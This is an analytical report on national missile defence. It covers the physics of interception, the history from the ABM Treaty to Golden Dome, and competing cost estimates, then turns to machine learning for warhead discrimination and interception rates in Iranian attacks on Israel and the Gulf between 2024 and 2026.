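An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour. Its motors burn for the first three to five minutes, called the boost phase. During this phase the missile is large, very bright in infrared and still carrying all its warheads and decoys, so one hit stops them all. But the defence has to notice the launch, decide to fire and reach the missile before the motors stop. An interceptor can do this only from within several hundred kilometres, and many Russian and Chinese launch sites are too far inland for ships or aircraft to get that close, which is the main reason for putting interceptors in orbit.

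The midcourse phase, when the warheads coast through space, lasts about 20 minutes. This is long enough for interceptors in Alaska to protect the whole country, and perhaps for a second attempt if the first one misses. But space has no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a balloon released with a warhead follows the same path at the same speed. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon, so the decoys only have to look like that balloon. Telling warheads from decoys and debris (discrimination) is the central problem of midcourse defence.

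In the terminal phase, the last minute or so, the atmosphere slows the balloons and the warheads pull ahead. This makes it much easier to tell warheads from decoys, but an interceptor has so little time that it can protect only a small area around its launcher. Such a defence suits silos better than cities. If half the missiles in a silo field survive, the country keeps a powerful second-strike capability, but the defence of a city fails if even one warhead gets through.

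### From the ABM Treaty to the interceptors in Alaska

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build missile defences covering their whole territories. Each expected the other to respond to a national defence by building more missiles, which would leave both poorer and no safer. The treaty banned interceptors in space and allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, while the United States defended a silo field in North Dakota until 1976, when it shut the site down after a few months of full operation.

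President Reagan reopened the question of national missile defence in March 1983, when he asked scientists in a speech to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces the idea of orbiting interceptors to BAMBI, a 1961 Air Force project, and describes SDI's last major design, Brilliant Pebbles, as more or less the same as the interceptors now under consideration. Each "pebble" would have carried its own sensors, so it would not have needed separate satellites to find its targets.

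In 1985, Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, said any such system had to survive an attack and cost less to expand than the extra missiles needed to overcome it. No SDI design met both conditions. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping up to 200 warheads, and the Clinton administration ended the programme in 1993, after it had spent about $30 billion.

The Clinton administration planned a smaller, ground-based defence. According to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a reference page from a Washington think tank, flight tests of the interceptors began in 1997. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and put the first interceptors into silos in 2004. It now has 44, of which 40 are in Alaska and four in California. Radars follow the warhead after the missile burns out and direct an interceptor towards a predicted meeting point. There the interceptor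 releases a small "kill vehicle", which has to pick out the warhead and collide with it.

The interceptors have hit their targets in between 55% and 60% of about 20 tests since 1999, depending on which tests one counts. The Pentagon first tested the system against a target of intercontinental range in 2017, and first fired two interceptors at one target in 2019. Another test succeeded in December 2023. In every test, the people running the defence had helped to plan the attack. Writing before the 2023 test, Sankaran and Fetter called the system "limited and unproven" because it had not been shown to defeat countermeasures that are simple and cheap compared with building a nuclear-armed missile.

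Much of the kill vehicle's technology dates from the 1990s. Its replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, passed two important tests before a design review planned for 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*). Motor problems had delayed the interceptor by 18 months.

### How many warheads 44 interceptors can stop

Suppose each interceptor has a 55% chance of destroying a warhead. If misses are independent, four interceptors fired at the same warhead all miss about 4% of the time (0.45⁴), so they destroy it about 96% of the time. At four per warhead, 44 interceptors are enough for 11 warheads.

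That 96% applies to each warhead separately. The chance of stopping all 11 is 0.96¹¹, or about 63%, so the defence would let at least one through more than a third of the time.

The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Interceptors of the same design, using the same radar data, will often make the same mistake. If a decoy fools every interceptor fired at a warhead one time in five, the defence can't stop the warhead more than 80% of the time, however many interceptors it fires.

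| Interceptors per warhead | Misses independent | Decoy fools all of them 1 time in 5 | Decoy fools all of them 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 44% | 52% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% | 76% |
| 4 | 96% | 77% | 91% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 80% | 95% |

Firing eight interceptors instead of four raises the figure in the third column by only three percentage points. Firing four but making the decoy four times less likely to work raises it by 14 points. A defence that already fires several shots at each warhead therefore gains more from better discrimination than from more interceptors.

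If all 11 missiles carry the same decoy, errors can affect the whole attack, and all 11 warheads might get through one time in five. A government could not discover this by averaging its test results, because the tests would include few or no decoys of that kind.

### The $1.2 trillion estimate

Trump's order called for a defence against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any country. Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, called this a fundamental shift in American policy because it explicitly aimed to counter the nuclear forces of Russia and China. At his request, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the cost of such a system. The Pentagon had not released a design, so the CBO based its own on the text of the order.

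CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (May 2026) puts the cost at about $1.2 trillion "to develop, deploy, and operate for 20 years". The table takes CBO's cost estimates from New Space Economy and the description of each layer from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

| Part of the system | Size | Cost over 20 years |
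|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in orbit | 7,800 satellites | $743 billion |
| Upper ground layer, for midcourse | 3 sites with 60 interceptors each | $46 billion |
| Lower ground layer | 4 sites with 48 interceptors each | $29 billion |
| Regional defences | 35 sites | $187 billion |
| Tracking satellites | 135 satellites | $90 billion |
| Other research and integration | – | $92 billion |

The 7,800 satellites could fire at only ten missiles launched at nearly the same time, using two interceptors for each, and some of those missiles would still get through. The orbital layer would therefore cost $74 billion for each missile in the salvo. With five times as many interceptors, its cost would rise to about $3 trillion. China's three new silo fields alone have about 320 silos.

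CBO's report describes the system as far more capable than current defences but says it "would not be an impenetrable shield". A full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it.

A disarming strike would leave a smaller attack to defend against. In the hypothetical example at the start, 140 of 400 warheads survived, 90 of them on submarines. The upper ground layer has 180 interceptors, enough to fire two at each of 90 warheads. If each shot has a 55% chance of hitting, about 18 of those 90 would get through, along with the 50 not fired at, leaving 68 warheads and any decoys for the other layers. The orbital layer could reduce the attack first, but a single American-style submarine carries 20 missiles and could launch them close enough together to exceed that layer's limit of ten.

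### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of position

A satellite can stay above one point on the Earth only from about 36,000 kilometres up, which is too far to reach a missile in its boost phase. CBO's interceptors would orbit at 300 to 500 kilometres, where they would circle the Earth in about an hour and a half and pass over a launch site in a few minutes. The defence therefore needs thousands of interceptors spread around the rest of the planet to keep 20 within reach at all times.

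A rough calculation gives a similar number. Dividing 7,800 satellites by 20 gives 390 in orbit for each one in position. If those 390 were spread evenly, each would have to cover 1/390 of the Earth's surface, or about 1.3 million square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of roughly 645 kilometres. An interceptor averaging a little over four kilometres per second could travel that radius in two and a half minutes.

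Time matters so much because the area an interceptor can cover grows with the square of the distance it can travel. Suppose the defence needs 90 seconds to detect a launch and fire. The interceptor then has 210 seconds to reach a missile that burns for five minutes, but only 90 seconds to reach one that burns for three. Defending against the faster-burning missile therefore requires more than five times as many satellites. An opponent can build such missiles, though they may carry less.

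The ten-missile limit applies to launches that are close together in place and time. Missiles fired from another continent would face different satellites, and so would missiles fired from the same field ten minutes later. An attacker would therefore want to launch all its missiles at once from a small area. It could also destroy some of the satellites beforehand, since their orbits are predictable.

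Satellites in low orbits also last only about five years, because the thin air at that height drags them down. According to CBO, as quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000 satellites. At $22 million each, they would cost $660 billion, most of the cost of the layer. Interceptors in silos can last 20 years or more, and engineers can repair and improve them in that time.

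### The Pentagon's $185 billion

Trump said in May 2025 that Golden Dome would cost $175 billion and be finished in three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, later raised the figure to $185 billion over ten years. He says the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) reached its $1.2 trillion estimate by pricing old technology designed to defend small areas and multiplying it to cover a country, while the actual design is different and mostly secret.

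CBO acknowledges that it does not know Golden Dome's design. David Mosher, its director of national security analysis, said in August that the agency had asked for briefings without success and had based its cost estimate on the executive order because "nobody knows what they're building yet" (*Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

Nobody can estimate the price of an undisclosed system, so the objection is partly fair, but it does not show that $185 billion would pay for what Trump ordered. At CBO's price, the first 7,800 interceptor satellites would cost about $172 billion, before any replacements. Even without the orbital layer, CBO's system would cost $448 billion over 20 years. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, estimated in 2025 that $1 trillion would buy enough orbiting interceptors to stop five missiles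 in their boost phase, along with defences against 50 gliders and 50 warheads in midcourse. Harrison told Defense One (2026) that the gap between the official figure and CBO's could only mean that "the administration is not actually building what the executive order described".

Guetlein came close to confirming this on 17 September 2026, when he said Golden Dome would give priority to defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". Decapitation means a surprise attack on the country's leaders. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that a first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing defences to counter these two threats. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as lasers and other directed-energy weapons.

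These aims are more realistic. An attack on leaders in Washington might involve only a few warheads aimed at one city, and a small terminal defence can help against that. North Korea's arsenal is small enough for midcourse interceptors to matter. Peters (2026), in *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, argues that missile defence can also give leaders more time and options in a crisis. A president who expects most of a small attack to fail is under less pressure to retaliate before the first warhead lands. Rivals might still plan for the larger system described in the original order.

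### Money and tests up to November 2026

Congress gave Golden Dome nearly $25 billion in 2025. Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, said in November 2026 that all of its funding was committed to contracts. The next year's funding is much less certain. The Pentagon requested only $398 million through the ordinary budget and $17.1 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate majority pass spending without the other party's votes. In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune indicated that a second reconciliation package for the programme was unlikely. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators instead proposed adding $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget and asked for an independent cost estimate within 90 days of their bill becoming law.

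The Pentagon had also run two large tests of Golden Dome by August 2026, one of them at White Sands in New Mexico in June. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, told DefenseScoop that they were designed to check software and new links between sensors and weapons (*Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). Holmes said the command system had "passed with flying colors". The Pentagon has published almost nothing about what counted as passing, so these results are weak evidence of how the system would perform in an attack.

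The orbiting interceptors are at an earlier stage. Twelve companies passed a first round of ground tests, which included moving data from sensors to interceptors and running spacecraft engines. Flight tests should begin in 2027. The companies will have to send an interceptor to a chosen point in space, which is easier than hitting an accelerating missile. Each one that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first will receive another $40 million.

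### What machine learning could do between launch and interception

Guetlein lists AI among the technologies he expects to "drive down" the cost per kill. Mosher agrees that new technology could lower costs over time, especially in space, but not in the near term.

Machine learning could save time in the boost phase. A trained program might recognise a launch from the first seconds of infrared data and predict where the missile is heading. If this cut the delay before firing from 90 seconds to 60, an interceptor would have 120 seconds instead of 90 to reach a missile whose boost phase lasts three minutes. By the same rough geometry as before, the defence would need about 44% fewer satellites. But a person would have even less time to notice a mistake, such as a civilian rocket classified as an attack.

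When a hundred pieces travel close together, a tracking program can easily mix up two of them and direct the interceptor to the wrong one. Established mathematical methods do most of the tracking. Machine learning can help when the objects cross, break up or turn.

A program can discriminate between warheads and decoys using small differences in how they behave. A heavy warhead cools more slowly than a thin balloon when the two pass into the Earth's shadow, and it may spin or wobble differently. A classifier could combine many such clues, each too weak to identify the warhead on its own.

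If an attack consisted of five warheads and 95 decoys, a defence with 44 interceptors and no way to tell them apart could target fewer than half the objects. A classifier that correctly kept 95% of the warheads and wrongly kept 10% of the decoys would leave about 14 objects, so the defence could fire three interceptors at each. The chance of stopping all five warheads would then be about 48%, if errors are independent.

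Raising the detection threshold to save interceptors is dangerous, because a warhead that the classifier mislabels as a decoy arrives without being fired at. In the example, there is a 23% chance that the classifier mislabels at least one of the five warheads.

The command software also has to assign interceptors to targets. Firing four at once at each warhead wastes interceptors when the first two would have been enough. If there is time to fire two, check the result and fire two more only at the survivors, the defence still stops 96% of warheads but uses an average of 2.4 interceptors per warhead. The 44 interceptors would then cover about 18 warheads instead of 11. Ordinary mathematics can largely work out the best assignment. Machine learning is more useful for judging from the debris whether the first shots worked. If the program mistook 10% of surviving warheads for destroyed ones,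 the share stopped would fall only from 96% to 94%.

### An opponent who chooses the decoys

The classifier in that example needs training data. The United States has run about 20 intercept tests in a quarter of a century, all against targets that Americans built. It can observe other countries' missile tests, but those countries decide what to show. Designers therefore rely on simulated decoys, and the classifier learns the designers' assumptions, as does a warning system trained on simulated attacks. Against unfamiliar decoys, the classifier could be confidently wrong, like the Air Force's experimental target-recognition program.

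More tests would help, but not quickly. To be 95% confident that a decoy fools the defence less than one time in 20, testers would need 59 tests in a row in which the decoy failed to fool it. At the pace of testing since 1999, that would take about 70 years, and the result would apply only to the kinds of decoy tested.

The attacker can also change the decoys after the classifier has been trained. If new balloons made the classifier keep 40% of the decoys as possible warheads instead of 10%, about 43 objects would remain. The defence could fire only one interceptor at each, and its chance of stopping all five warheads would fall from 48% to about 4%. The attacker can make every balloon slightly different, or heat some of them, so that the real warheads no longer stand out even if no balloon imitates them perfectly.

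This advantage has limits. The attacker cannot test its decoys against the real classifier, which is secret. A country such as North Korea has also had few chances to test decoys on long-range missiles. Some decoys would probably fail to inflate or would separate badly. Defenders can retrain their software in days, while replacing the decoys on deployed missiles takes much longer. But retraining requires data on the new decoys, and the first good data might come from the attack itself.

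A government can accept this uncertainty if it only wants some protection against North Korea, but not if it is relying on its defence to stop retaliation after it launches a disarming strike.

### Parnas and software that nobody can rehearse

David Parnas, a leading software engineer, raised a related objection in June 1985, when he resigned from a panel advising SDI on computing. He had worked on military software for years and did not object to defence research in general. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, he argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software SDI needed.

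An engineer who tests a bridge with one load can infer how it will behave under a slightly smaller one, but a program with one wrong character can work in a million cases and fail completely in the next. Programmers make large systems reliable by correcting the errors they find in use, whereas a missile defence would have to work in its first real battle, which would be over in half an hour. Its programmers would not know exactly what the enemy's missiles and decoys would do, or which of its own computers and sensors would still be working. Parnas did not expect artificial intelligence or automatic programming to solve these problems. He thought mathematical proofs of correctness would be of little use when nobody could write down precisely what the system had to do.

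The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Group, gave the main official reply. It agreed that a single, tightly coordinated program would be too fragile, and blamed the early designs for requiring one. It proposed letting groups of sensors and weapons work largely on their own, so that engineers could test each group separately and a failure in one would not spread to the others. Other defenders compared SDI with the telephone network, a huge software system that worked well despite its faults. Parnas answered that the telephone network was in use every day and no enemy was trying to destroy it. He also doubted that the separate groups would be independent, since they would share designs, assumptions and data. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment largely sided with him, concluding that the system had a significant chance of failing catastrophically the first time it was used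 in war.

CBO's design follows the Eastport approach in that each layer could operate alone if it lost contact with national command. This protects against broken links, but the layers would still be vulnerable if the tracking satellites they all rely on made the same error.

Programmers can now use formal verification, which was barely practical in 1985. A computer checks a mathematical proof that a program does exactly what its specification requires. In 2009 a team in Australia completed such a proof for the roughly 9,000 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about 20 person-years. Estimates of SDI's software ran to ten million lines, which would have taken about 22,000 person-years to verify at that rate. AI systems can now write both code and proofs, and because a simple program checks the proofs, engineers do not have to trust the AI. This removes much of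 the labour, and with it a large part of Parnas's concern about ordinary programming errors.

In 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's clock had a tiny rounding error that grew the longer the system ran, and after about 100 hours of continuous operation the software looked for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. Trying to prove that the software met its specification would have exposed the error if the specification had required accurate tracking after 100 hours. But the designers had expected the battery to run for much shorter periods, so they might well have specified and proved accurate tracking only for those periods.

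The same gap is wider for Golden Dome. Engineers could prove that the command software never sends two interceptors to the same object by accident, or that it keeps working when any three computers fail. But nobody can define mathematically what a Russian decoy will look like in 2035, so nobody can prove that a classifier will recognise one. Verified code would reduce failures from programming mistakes, and a larger share of the remaining failures would come from wrong assumptions about the enemy.

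The narrower aim of September 2026 weakens Parnas's objection in another way. He argued against a system that would let the United States stop relying on deterrence. If the defence is only insurance against a small attack, untrustworthy software is still better than none, as long as it does not fire at the wrong things and nobody takes greater risks because of it.

### Cheaper satellites, the same orbits

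Launch costs have already fallen. Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome's need for more SBIs may moot savings from lower launch* (2025) reports an earlier CBO calculation in which cheaper rockets cut the price of a small orbital layer from $264 billion to $161 billion, and of a large one from $831 billion to $542 billion. Cheaper launches can save little more, because the 2026 estimate already assumes a launch price of $500 per kilogram, at which launches make up less than 5% of the layer's cost.

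AI has more scope to cut the cost of the satellites themselves. Each costs $22 million, which includes a great deal of engineering, testing and skilled assembly, and a run of 30,000 would suit automated factories. If Pimpale is right that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, and the saving applied to the entire orbital layer, the layer's cost would fall from $743 billion to about $74 billion. The United States could afford that, but it is still $7.4 billion for each missile the layer could engage at once. Modern intercontinental missiles cost well under $1 billion apiece, even including new silos. The layer would therefore fail Nitze's test, because the attacker could still add missiles more cheaply than the defender could add satellites to match them.

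Making engineering faster or cheaper would not change how fast a satellite moves in low orbit, how long a rocket motor burns or how a balloon travels in a vacuum. A laser could get around one of these limits because its beam arrives almost instantly. If it could destroy a missile from 2,000 kilometres away instead of 645, the defence would need about a tenth as many satellites. The laser would have to hold its beam on the missile long enough to damage it, and it would need power and cooling in orbit. Mosher does not expect high-energy lasers in space to be ready soon. AI might shorten the design work, but engineers would still have to build, launch and test them.

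Ground-based interceptors face fewer physical obstacles. They are expensive mostly because they are built in small numbers and have complicated kill vehicles, and cheaper engineering could help with both. If the United States could buy ten times as many for the same money, it would have 440, enough to fire four at each of 110 warheads. It would still have to find those warheads among the decoys, and an opponent could use the same cheaper engineering to design decoy balloons.

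## Missile defence in combat: Israel and the Gulf, 2024 to 2026

The American interceptors in Alaska have faced only test targets, but Iran fired about 1,500 ballistic missiles at Israel between April 2024 and April 2026, and hundreds more at the Gulf states. These missiles carried conventional explosives about 2,000 kilometres or less, which makes them much easier to stop than intercontinental missiles. But the fighting also tested how well a defence works when many missiles arrive together, interceptors run low or the attacker destroys a radar, which planned trials rarely do.

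Israel's missile defence has several layers. Arrow-3 interceptors collide with warheads above the atmosphere, and Arrow-2 and David's Sling target the remaining warheads at lower altitudes. The United States has added ship-based SM-3 interceptors and two land-based systems, Patriot and the longer-range THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense). Iron Dome, the best-known Israeli system, is designed for short-range rockets.

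### What an interception rate counts

In *Burn Rate*, a study for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), Cicurel (2025) estimates that Iran fired 574 ballistic missiles at Israel in June 2025. The defenders let 316 fall on open ground, tried to intercept the other 258 and stopped 201. The remaining 57 hit populated areas. On these figures, the defenders stopped 78% of the missiles they tried to intercept and 35% of all those fired, while 90% of those fired did not hit populated areas.

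| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles shot down, out of all fired | 201 ÷ 574 | 35% |
| Missiles shot down, out of those engaged | 201 ÷ 258 | 78% |
| Missiles that did not hit a populated area, out of all fired | 517 ÷ 574 | 90% |

The 78% is the best measure of the defence because it excludes missiles that fell in the desert. Those missiles landed there because Iran's aim was poor, and the defenders were right not to use interceptors on them, so they should count as neither successes nor failures of the defence.

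The 258 is an estimate that Cicurel derived from the Israeli military's figures. The military said that it had stopped 86% and that 36 missiles had hit populated areas, and Cicurel assumed that those 36 were the other 14% of the missiles engaged. Cicurel then replaced the 36 with JINSA's count of 57 hits but kept the 258. Using 57 in both steps would give about 407 missiles engaged and bring the rate back to 86%. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* (2025) describes the 86% as a share of all missiles launched towards Israel. That would mean more than 470 interceptions, more than the number of long-range interceptors that outside analysts think the defenders fired, so the ministry's wording is probably imprecise.

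The next table compares the four Iranian campaigns against Israel. The outside estimates for 2024 come from *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?* (Fetter and Wright, 2025). The Times of Israel reported the claims of about 90%. The 92% figure comes from a military spokesman quoted in *Iran has fired 400 missiles at Israel, 92 percent intercepted* (Arab News, 2026).

| Campaign | Ballistic missiles fired | Israeli claim | Outside estimate |
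|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 110–130 | 99%, including drones | 80–87% |
| October 2024 | 181 | about 90% | at most 80–86%, around Tel Aviv |
| June 2025 | 550–574 | about 90%, later 86% | about 78% |
| 28 February to 8 April 2026 | about 650 | about 92% | no reliable estimate |

The 99% interception rate for April 2024 included more than 200 slow drones, and aircraft shot down nearly all of them. According to American officials, about half the ballistic missiles failed on their own. Of the 50 to 70 that still threatened Israel, nine or ten got through.

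In October Iran sent no drones, used more reliable missiles and launched them close together, leaving the defenders no time to reload. At least 32 missiles hit the Nevatim air base. Fetter and Wright exclude Nevatim from their estimate because Israel may have saved its interceptors for the cities. They count only the 50 to 65 missiles that threatened the Tel Aviv area, where at least nine or ten landed.

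Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* uses a video that a Jordanian photographer took near Amman to estimate interception rates of about 80% around Tel Aviv and 65% at the Nevatim base. The rate at Nevatim may be lower because Israel chose not to defend the base fully, or because the attack overwhelmed the defences there, since about half the missiles that got past the upper layer of Israel's defences were heading for it. The upper layer had fired about 30 interceptors and stopped at most 15 missiles.

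By 2026 Iran had changed its warheads. About half the missiles it fired at Israel carried cluster munitions, according to The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026). If a cluster warhead releases its dozens of small bombs high enough, the lower layers of missile defence face dozens of targets instead of one. According to leaked Israeli figures in Al-Quds, 77 missiles got through, 61 of them with cluster warheads.

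Gulf governments claimed even higher rates. The United Arab Emirates said it detected 137 ballistic missiles on the first day of the 2026 war and intercepted all but five, which fell in the sea (Binnie 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). It also claimed to have intercepted 195 of the 209 drones detected that day. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* finds such rates plausible but notes that the United States had not verified them. *Saudi Arabia shoots down 90 per cent of Houthi missiles* (Harding 2026) cites an intelligence assessment that Saudi Arabia stopped 252 of 278 attacks by the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, over five months.

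Official reports of interceptions can also be wrong. NDTV cites a database that lists two Iranian strikes on Jordan in the first days of the war, both reportedly intercepted. But in those same days, an Iranian strike destroyed an American radar at a Jordanian air base.

### How quickly interceptors run out

Defenders usually fire at least two interceptors at each missile. If two together stop 80% to 85% of missiles, each would stop about 55% to 60% on its own.

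| Interceptor | Approximate cost | Cost of firing two |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow-3 | $2–4 million | $4–8 million |
| Patriot (PAC-3) | $3.7 million | $7.4 million |
| SM-3 Block IB | $10–12.5 million | $20–25 million |
| THAAD | $12.7 million | $25 million |

Fetter and Wright think Iran can probably build a medium-range missile for less than $1 million, so the defence spends at least four times as much as the attacker, and about 25 times as much with THAAD. Cicurel's prices for Iranian missiles range from $250,000 to $8 million, and two Arrow-3s cost no more than an $8 million missile. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the price of military hardware in general tenfold, but even with that reduction two THAAD interceptors would cost $2.5 million.

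A government also has to weigh the cost of interceptors against the damage they prevent. Israel's defence ministry says the country's defences prevented more than $15 billion of property damage in June 2025. Cicurel estimates that the interceptors cost about $1.5 billion, while the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) puts the cost at between $2.7 billion and $4.7 billion. But in October 2024 Iran aimed mostly at air bases, and Fetter and Wright find that the interceptors and the remaining damage together cost at least as much as the property damage would have cost with no defence.

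The supply of interceptors was a tighter limit than money. The United States had 452 THAAD interceptors before the 2026 war and between 234 and 278 by July, according to CSIS estimates reported in Stars and Stripes (2026). Its stock of Patriot interceptors had fallen by about two-thirds, to roughly 800. JINSA estimated that the Emirates and Kuwait might have used about 75% of their Patriot interceptors, and Bahrain 87%.

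Cronkite News (2026) cites an estimate that American forces fired 198 THAAD interceptors in the first 16 days, or 12.4 a day. The table shows how long 452 interceptors would have lasted at that pace if new ones went straight into use.

| Production | Days until the stock runs out |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5 |
| 96 a year (the current rate) | 37.3 |
| 400 a year (the manufacturer's target) | 40.1 |

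Quadrupling production would have extended the supply of interceptors by less than three days. It would help far more between wars, cutting the time needed to replace 198 interceptors from about two years to six months. The starting stock is uncertain. Earlier CSIS figures imply about 360 interceptors, which would have lasted 29 days.

The interceptor stock did not run out, largely because strikes on launchers and tunnels had cut Iran's rate of fire. But the roughly 250 interceptors left in July were enough to engage only 125 missiles, at two interceptors per missile, and American officials believed in November that Iran still had at least 1,500 missiles. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a CSIS analysis by Park, projects that SM-3 stocks will return to their pre-war level in early 2029 and THAAD stocks at the end of that year. Past orders were small, and deliveries from new orders take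 about three years to begin.

### Attacks on the radars

A THAAD battery normally has 48 interceptors and one radar, the AN/TPY-2, which guides them all. Small Wars Journal (2026) says only 13 of these radars exist. On 1 or 2 March 2026 Iran hit one at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, more than 500 miles from Iran. A CNN report carried by KQ2 describes two craters in the sand nearby and says all five of the radar's trailers appeared destroyed or seriously damaged. An American official later confirmed the loss of the radar, which cost nearly $500 million.

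Iran also hit at least one of the three faces of a much larger early-warning radar in Qatar, according to The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*. The Aviationist (2026) values the radar at about $1.1 billion and says it is unclear from ground photographs whether it still worked. A Washington Post review of satellite images, reprinted as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported*, found damage to THAAD radars and equipment at two sites in the Emirates as well. Aris's *Satellites show extent of Iranian precision strikes* (2026) reports extensive damage to all four THAAD radars in the region, but the other accounts confirm only the loss in Jordan.

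Losing one radar can make $610 million worth of interceptors useless until a replacement arrives. Suppose a battery stops 90% of missiles with its radar and none without it, and the attacker has a 20% chance of destroying the radar first. The battery then stops 72% of missiles on average, and extra interceptors cannot raise that above 80%. Instead of buying more interceptors, the defender would do better to buy a second radar, move the first one often or connect the battery to sensors elsewhere.

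The regional defence as a whole did not collapse. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* still described interception rates in July as high, though not perfect. Other radars were working, and the American military hurried to replace the one in Jordan. A country under nuclear attack would have only minutes to replace a radar. Machine learning could help combine readings from the remaining radars and satellites, but if none of them can measure a warhead's path precisely enough, the interceptor will miss.

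### What the software decides

Radar measures an incoming missile's position and speed, and software predicts where it will land. The software compares that point with a map of defended areas, chooses an interceptor that can arrive in time and calculates where the two should meet. Depending on the system and its settings, the crew may have to approve the launch or may only be able to stop it.

Working out where a missile will land mostly needs no machine learning, because an ordinary warhead's path is predictable once the motor has burned out. But if the measured speed is wrong by ten metres per second with 200 seconds left, the predicted impact point is off by about two kilometres. Engineers therefore have to add a margin around each town. Widening it lets fewer dangerous missiles through but wastes more interceptors on harmless ones.

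Iron Dome makes this selection for short-range rockets, but according to Arms Control Wonk, it is unclear whether Israel used similar software against ballistic missiles in October 2024. If Cicurel is right that the defenders let 316 missiles fall in June 2025, they made the same kind of choice, either with software or manually. At two interceptors per missile, that would have saved 632 interceptors.

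Assigning interceptors to missiles is a standard mathematical problem too. Patriot entered service in the 1980s and Iron Dome in 2011, before modern neural networks were in wide use, so their original software must have depended mainly on physics and hand-written rules. Later versions may include machine learning, which would be most useful for distinguishing a warhead from the spent rocket falling behind it, or for predicting the path of a warhead that can steer. The software is secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is machine learning.

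Missile-defence software also has to recognise objects it should not target, such as friendly aircraft. In 2003 a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and the Patriot crew, with little time to check, fired and killed both airmen. On 1 March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during heavy Iranian fire, according to JINSA. It is unclear whether automation contributed to the Kuwaiti mistake.

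The evidence that machine learning improved interception is weak. Israel's defence ministry praised the "exceptional performance" of its digital, AI and electronic-warfare capabilities in June 2025 but gave no measurements of AI's contribution. Ynet's *Day 20* reports that the military put its interception rate at about 90% in the 2026 war, compared with roughly 80% in June 2025. But Iran's salvos were much smaller in 2026, often only one or two missiles, and Israel had had time to upgrade its interceptors.

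Some of the improvement may also come from a change in counting. By 27 March the military had acknowledged 39 hits, and Iran had probably fired roughly 490 missiles, so about 8% had hit. The 92% could therefore be the share of all missiles fired that did not hit. By that measure, the rate in June 2025 was already at least 90%.

In an interview relayed in The Yeshiva World's *SMOKING GUN*, Israeli missile-defence officers said they had searched impact sites for parts of Iranian missiles and used what they found to improve the defences during the war. They said one part helped them solve a serious technical problem. Recordings of hundreds of real attacks would be far better training data than the 20 or so intercept tests of the American national system. A classifier trained on these recordings could become good at recognising Iranian warheads, but it would learn little about Russian decoys.

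### Why the same rate fails against nuclear weapons

The 650 missiles that Iran fired at Israel up to 8 April 2026 killed 20 civilians and foreign nationals there. A conventional warhead destroys or damages a reinforced building only within 10 to 20 metres, and most people had time to reach shelter. Fetter and Wright estimate that one Hiroshima-sized bomb over Tel Aviv would kill 100,000 people. They estimate that nine or ten such weapons, the same as the number of missiles that got through in April 2024, could kill or injure half of Israel's population.

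They calculate that if ten nuclear missiles faced a defence that stops 85%, there would be an 80% chance of at least one getting through. Reducing that chance to 10% would require stopping 99% of the missiles, or 99.8% if there were 50. In the earlier example of a disarming strike, 140 warheads survived. Even a defence that stopped 92%, the rate Israel claims, would let about 11 of them through.

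A defence against nuclear missiles could not save interceptors by letting more than half the missiles fall on open ground, because a warhead that explodes there can spread fallout over a city downwind. Long-range missiles travel more than twice as fast as Iran's and can carry decoys, which Iran's apparently did not. A defence of the whole United States would also have to cover about 470 times the area of Israel.

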